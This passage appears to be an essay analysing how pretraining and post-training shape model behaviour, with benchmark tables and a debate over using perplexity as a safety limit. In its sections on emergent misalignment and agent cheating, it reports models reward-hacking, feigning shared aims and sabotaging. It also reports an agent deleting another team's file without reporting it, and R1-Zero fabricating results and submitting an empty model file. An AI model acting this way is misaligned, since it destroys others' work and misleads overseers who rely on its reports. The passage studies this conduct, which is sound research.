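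Ji and colleagues tested for that tendency in two ways. First, they fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three parts, saved a checkpoint after each part, and collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in the closest one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. They take this to mean that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves to a later one. But the later checkpoint had already trained on all the earlier one's data, while the earlier one had not seen the later data. That alone could make the earlier answers easier to predict, without any influence from pretraining.

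The second test gives stronger evidence. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews, then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models with more positive training wrote more positively at first, but they lost that tone faster and ended up more negative than the others. The decline then levelled off, as would be expected if the models had nearly returned to their pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared with safe and unsafe conversations in place of film reviews. The effect was stronger in larger models (up to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining (up to 3 trillion tokens).

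Training on negative reviews would make any model more negative, so a better test of drift would use further training unrelated to the behavior. Training on the conversation summaries in the table above comes close. It raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but Gemma's only from 1.8% to 2.0%, so such training evidently doesn't always cause drift. Llama's result doesn't prove that the model drifted back towards its pretrained behavior either, because practice at doing whatever the prompt asks could also make a model refuse less.

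### Narrow training with broad effects

A little further training can also make a model behave badly in ways that don't appear in the new data. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, described earlier. After Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions about a fifth of the time.

Betley and colleagues also found the effect after fine-tuning a base model, which had no safety training to lose. The narrow examples must have been enough to produce the bad conduct on their own, so the erosion of OpenAI's safety training isn't needed to explain it.

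Ordinary post-training can supply such examples by accident. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes two follow-up studies on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Taylor and colleagues trained models on harmless, low-stakes cheats, and the models went on to cheat in new settings and sometimes to behave harmfully in unrelated ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In some tests, it also pretended to share its developers' aims or took actions resembling sabotage.

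According to the persona account, this spread happens because the examples change what kind of character the assistant is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but affected some test questions much more than others. The pretrained model's internal states as it read those questions, before any narrow fine-tuning, helped predict which ones would be more affected. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal states in similar directions on the training and test prompts.

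Both findings suggest that pretraining determines which situations a model treats as alike, so training that changes its behaviour in one carries over to the others. The team also looked for a training schedule that would teach the narrow task equally well with less misalignment and did not find one, though this is only weak evidence that none exists.

Emergent misalignment and shallow refusals are compatible. Refusal training can change little beyond the opening of an answer, while training on a narrow task can change behaviour across many subjects. In both cases a small change to the model has a large effect on its behaviour, which makes control easy to establish and to lose.

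### Confidence and variety

Post-training can also change behavior that nobody meant to change. The clearest example is GPT-4's loss of calibration, the match between its confidence and its chance of being right. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. On a subset of MMLU, OpenAI's technical report gives 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training, so the typical gap grew from under one percentage point to more than seven.

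The RLHF formula given earlier, which reweights each answer by e^(r/β), shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model gives 70% to one letter and 30% to another, and its top choice is correct on 70% of such questions. If the reward model scores the first letter 0.2 higher and β is 0.1, that letter's probability rises to about 94.5%. The model still chooses the same letter and is right just as often, but the probability it assigns is now far too high.

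That kind of damage is fairly easy to repair. A developer can raise the temperature, which spreads the probabilities more evenly without changing the model's first choice, and choose the setting that best matches confidence to accuracy on questions with known answers. But a single temperature can correct the error only on average, since training will have inflated confidence in some answers more than in others.

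Lost variety is harder to reverse. West and Potts found that tuned models still preferred the number 7 after accounting for sampling temperature. They also had models play 500 games of rock paper scissors against a program that could see the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. The three tuned versions below are successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe applied to the same 70-billion-weight base model. Each score is the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. An ideal player would score 0 in the first game and about 71 in the second.

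| Training so far | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |

Nearly all of the loss came from SFT and DPO. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the final stage caused a further 5-point drop in each game, but most of the loss still came from the earlier stages. In rock paper scissors, the tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

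In a small contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original, while tuned models tended to write more pleasant ones. Raters in preference training often choose the pleasant poem, so the loss of originality may result from what developers reward. Asking for several outputs at once, as described earlier, recovers some variety. When variety matters most, a developer could stop after SFT or use the base model for first drafts.

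### Why finished models cheat at such different rates

Leading models go through a great deal of post-training but differ in how often they cheat on ordinary agent tasks, which suggests that post-training doesn't control behavior reliably. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of this kind of cheating in 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the results below come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

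| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The margins of error are wide (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but far too small to explain the gap between the highest and lowest results.

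The figures can't show which stage of training is responsible, because the models differ in pretraining text, mid-training, size and every step of post-training, and Gray Swan tests only the finished product. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a simple difference between companies can't explain the results. Ability also matters, because an agent that can't do a task honestly has more reason to cheat. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, and suggests that post-training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution.

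A low rate may also hold only in the conditions of the test. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents worked in teams with a shared record of work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied the cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. Examples in a prompt can make a base model behave like an assistant, and they also seem able to draw a finished assistant away from its usual behaviour without further training.

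Thaman comes closest to isolating the effect of one post-training stage, by comparing two models built on the same DeepSeek base. DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training relied mainly on SFT, cheated in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which had reinforcement learning and no SFT, cheated in 13.9%. (The test appears to contain 180 tasks, so these rates would mean 1 and 25 cheats.) In one run, R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its work, made up plausible results and submitted an empty file in place of the model.

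R1-Zero and V3 share their pretraining, so post-training must account for the difference in how often they cheat. But Thaman calls the comparison observational, because the models' entire post-training differed. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to cheat, or SFT may have taught V3 not to. The comparison doesn't include the base model's cheating rate, which would help decide between these explanations.

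A full comparison would apply the same two post-training recipes to each of two base models pretrained on different text. If the four finished models' cheating rates depended only on the recipe, post-training would be responsible, and if they depended only on the base model, pretraining would be. If a recipe worked on one base model and failed on the other, the two stages would have to be designed together.

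Researchers would also test a checkpoint after each stage, as in the Tülu results for games, to find where the behavior appears. Base models can rarely use tools well enough to cheat, so every checkpoint would first need the same short training in tool use. The score should count only tasks that all the checkpoints can complete honestly. The Allen Institute publishes checkpoints from the separate stages of Olmo 3, so an outside group could run this stage-by-stage test now. Only a developer with the budget for two pretraining runs could do the first part at the scale of the models in Gray Swan's table.

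## Whether a base model's loss measures what the finished model can do

Companies seldom let outsiders test their frontier base models, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining losses of their base models from the past several years. If ability comes mainly from pretraining, a base model's loss should predict what the finished model can do.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote for the company in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 that the many techniques behind modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. OpenAI made a similar claim about GPT-4 in 2023, but this time it published figures with the claim.

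### What OpenAI's numbers mean

The figures are log-perplexities, another name for the pretraining loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the first column below. The other columns are calculated from it using natural logarithms, which *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) also uses to explain the chart.

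| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | 1.31 |
| A model producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | 0.98 to 1.01 |

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens is 1/2, which isn't the share of tokens it guesses correctly.

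The differences look small because most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Suppose the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76 came from one token in ten. The loss on each of those tokens would have fallen by 1.5, making the right token about 4.5 times as likely. That would be a great improvement if those were the tokens where a programmer has to understand the problem. But slightly better guesses about indentation and variable names could produce the same fall, and we can't tell from the average which happened.

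It is also unclear how much further the loss can fall, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. If the lowest possible loss on this code were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss; if it were 0.3, about a quarter. Pachocki lists this unknown minimum among the difficulties with the measure.

The loss also does not indicate which abilities will appear at which value. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Pachocki could link 0.76 to mathematics only after a model with that loss had done the mathematics, so the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation not tied to any particular ability.

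Some of the measured progress may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that packs more text into each token gives an equally good model a higher loss per token, so the change could have hidden some progress. The held-out sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Ord also notes that newer models train on more code, which would make them better at predicting code.

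Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Paloma that measures perplexity separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, while OpenAI's series covers only one. With Paloma, researchers don't have to assume that a result on one kind carries over to the others.

### The change in February 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the series for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

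Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how the lines are drawn. Loss also fell unevenly during the slow period. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the first line falls in three and a half years. Mowshowitz notes that it then barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. So OpenAI's loss had dropped quickly once before, when the company moved to a much stronger base model.

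The loss curve doesn't show whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, because human researchers or larger training runs could have produced the same curve. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he expects AI to contribute to them.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation and criticizes METR for leaving it out. OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and then solved the problem. A model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, combined two years of accumulated research, as OpenAI's president Greg Brockman has described it. The company also had far more computing power than its last successful scale-up had used, so several larger runs could follow quickly. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2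 Astra, which leaves enough time for a large training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

I find this explanation of the flat period persuasive. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. If so, many of the points on the chart are the same base model under different names, and the line is flat because OpenAI was reusing that model, not because pretraining had stopped working.

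Anthropic's loss curve gives some further support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. A company that never paused would have less catching up to do. Still, a delay at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster at all.

Raschka asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would separate the explanations better than dates do. If the new models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, larger runs explain the break. If they lie well below it, better methods or data must account for part of it. There is weak evidence for the second case at Anthropic. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company disclosed training most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs,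 far less than outsiders had assumed. Better methods probably contributed more to those models than scale did, although the disclosure doesn't show whether people or AI systems found the methods.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

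*Anthropic の研究* (Faisal and oaoage, 2026) reports a comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
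| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140. The companies measure loss on different data, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable.

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, which did not have o3's large-scale reinforcement learning, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. Pretraining and post-training both seem to raise the score, but the loss reflects only pretraining. The lower loss may account for less than the full 10 points, because GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and OpenAI had probably improved its ordinary post-training by then.

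DeepSeek's open models V3 and R1 are a cleaner example because they were built on the same base model, so their pretraining loss is identical. In Epoch AI's public version of the index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, scores 139.7.

Kaplan concludes that a base model's loss roughly sets a minimum for what the finished model can do, but no maximum. A company can be fairly sure that a base model with a lower loss will make a good assistant after routine post-training, but it can't be sure how good the model could become after extensive reinforcement learning. The minimum is only a tendency, because poor post-training can turn a good base model into a poor assistant.

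Pachocki himself reports that chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its working before it answers, doesn't reduce the model's perplexity. Such reasoning does help o1 and o3 solve problems, so perplexity can't be expected to track an ability that depends on it, which helps to explain the gap.

But Kaplan's figures are consistent with Pachocki's claim about where intelligence comes from. The index scores finished models in ordinary use, so reinforcement learning may only have made existing abilities reliable, as it seems to have done in most of the pass@k studies on competition mathematics. Pachocki could be right that later training harnesses what pretraining supplies, even if Kaplan is right that the amount harnessed varies too much for loss to measure what the finished model can do.

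### Why the capability indices show no matching break

The mismatch also appears over time. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without such reasoning. OpenAI's ability scores therefore sped up while its loss was flat. Then, when its loss began to fall quickly, the scores did not speed up again. Between December 2025 and June 2026 the top score went from 155.1 to 162.5, or about 15 points a year. (Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so a modest change of pace could go unnoticed.)

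nostalgebraist breaks the index down by company in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes mark the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which came later at Anthropic. Others attribute Anthropic's change to coding agents that help with AI research, but nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's in 2024, when agents were much weaker. If nostalgebraist is right, the breaks in ability follow changes in post-training more closely than changes in loss.

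On December 5, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation for the missing break in 2026. They looked at ECI and METR's own capability index, neither of which shows a break. According to Techkoll, they hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long answer can score higher even if its base model predicts text no better, and both indices allow models to write at length. Under this hypothesis, OpenAI's models would have relied on different mixtures of better text prediction and better use of output tokens at different times.

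Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's index score rises by 14 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, better use of long answers might supply 12 of those points and better base models 2. In 2026, the split might be 5 and 9. The trend in base-model loss would then break sharply in 2026, even though the index kept rising at the same rate.

The difficulty with the hypothesis is that it requires one source of progress to have slowed down just as the other sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved its researchers and computing back to pretraining, or if the easiest gains from long reasoning had run out. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of computing is rising at OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes a shift of computing back to pretraining less likely. METR describes notes of this kind as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports, and the hypothesis has not yet been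 tested directly. In principle, a simple test would be to score the models again with a strict limit on output tokens. If the scores under that limit show a break in 2026, the hypothesis is probably right.

### Progress with the loss held fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic have given outsiders only a few pairs of losses and scores. With open models, anyone can measure both. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for 19 reasoning models with between 8 billion and a trillion weights, released from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted the equation

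ECI = a − bL + ct

where L is the base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and t is the finished model's release date. The coefficient c is how much the score rises per year among models with the same loss. It came out at 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), and the equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) would have happened without any improvement in loss.

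This is the best available estimate of how much pretraining and post-training each contribute, and it suggests that both matter. Ivanov also measured perplexity on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The choice of dataset made little difference, which weakens the objection that OpenAI measured only code.

However, nineteen models is a small sample, and newer models tend to have lower losses, so it is hard to separate the effect of loss from that of the date. The date also reflects everything that improved over those 18 months. For example, some open developers train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so part of the 6.9 points may come from another company's pretraining and reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models.

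### Loss as a basis for safety limits

Pachocki published the figures partly to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior has reached a concrete milestone. Loss is useful for this because a company can measure it before the model has learned to act as an agent, and because it keeps falling after models have mastered the benchmarks. A limit on loss also accounts for more efficient training methods, unlike a limit on computing.

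Kaplan worries most that such a limit could stop the wrong model. A limit of 0.89 in early 2025 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. He also thinks companies could shift the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. If they couldn't lower the loss, they might build smaller base models and apply more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. In the previous section's comparison, R1-Zero cheated far more often than DeepSeek-V3, which weakly supports this last worry.

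*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case of gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every token containing it a probability of zero. Since −log 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test makes the average loss infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice that, but a company could also change its tokenizer or training objective for legitimate reasons, and it might be unclear whether such a change counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

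Larsen and colleagues also worry that, while a limit on loss was in force, companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them on large runs. Ability could then jump when somebody lifted or broke the limit. Existing base models might also already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal, because a delay is valuable even if some faster progress follows, and companies could add other limits later. If Ivanov's estimate held for frontier models, a limit on loss would at best roughly halve the speed of progress, and would slow it less if companies moved their effort into post-training.

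According to Faisal, Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants three other measures alongside it: a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures track the dangers more directly than loss does. But a capability index, unlike loss, can't be calculated until the finished model exists, and it will be too low if the testers don't get the model to do its best. Loss can give early warning that a stronger model is possible, but it doesn't reliably show that a model below the limit is safe.

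### The data that would separate the two stages

OpenAI or Anthropic could learn much more by taking five checkpoints with different losses from one pretraining run and giving copies of each four different amounts of reinforcement learning. The company would then score all 20 finished models under several limits on output tokens.

The most important result would be whether reinforcement learning adds more to a better base model. If lower-loss checkpoints gained more from the same training, progress in post-training would depend on pretraining, and a limit on how low loss can go would eventually slow both. If every checkpoint gained about the same amount, post-training could keep raising ability under the limit. If the weaker checkpoints caught up, the limit would achieve little.

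The grid should also include base models that have the same loss but different training data. In the *OctoThinker* experiments, two collections of mathematical text raised the base model's scores by similar amounts, but only one prepared it for reinforcement learning. If larger models with equal loss responded differently to reinforcement learning, loss would not reliably predict the finished model's ability, even for a company that knew exactly how much post-training it planned to do.
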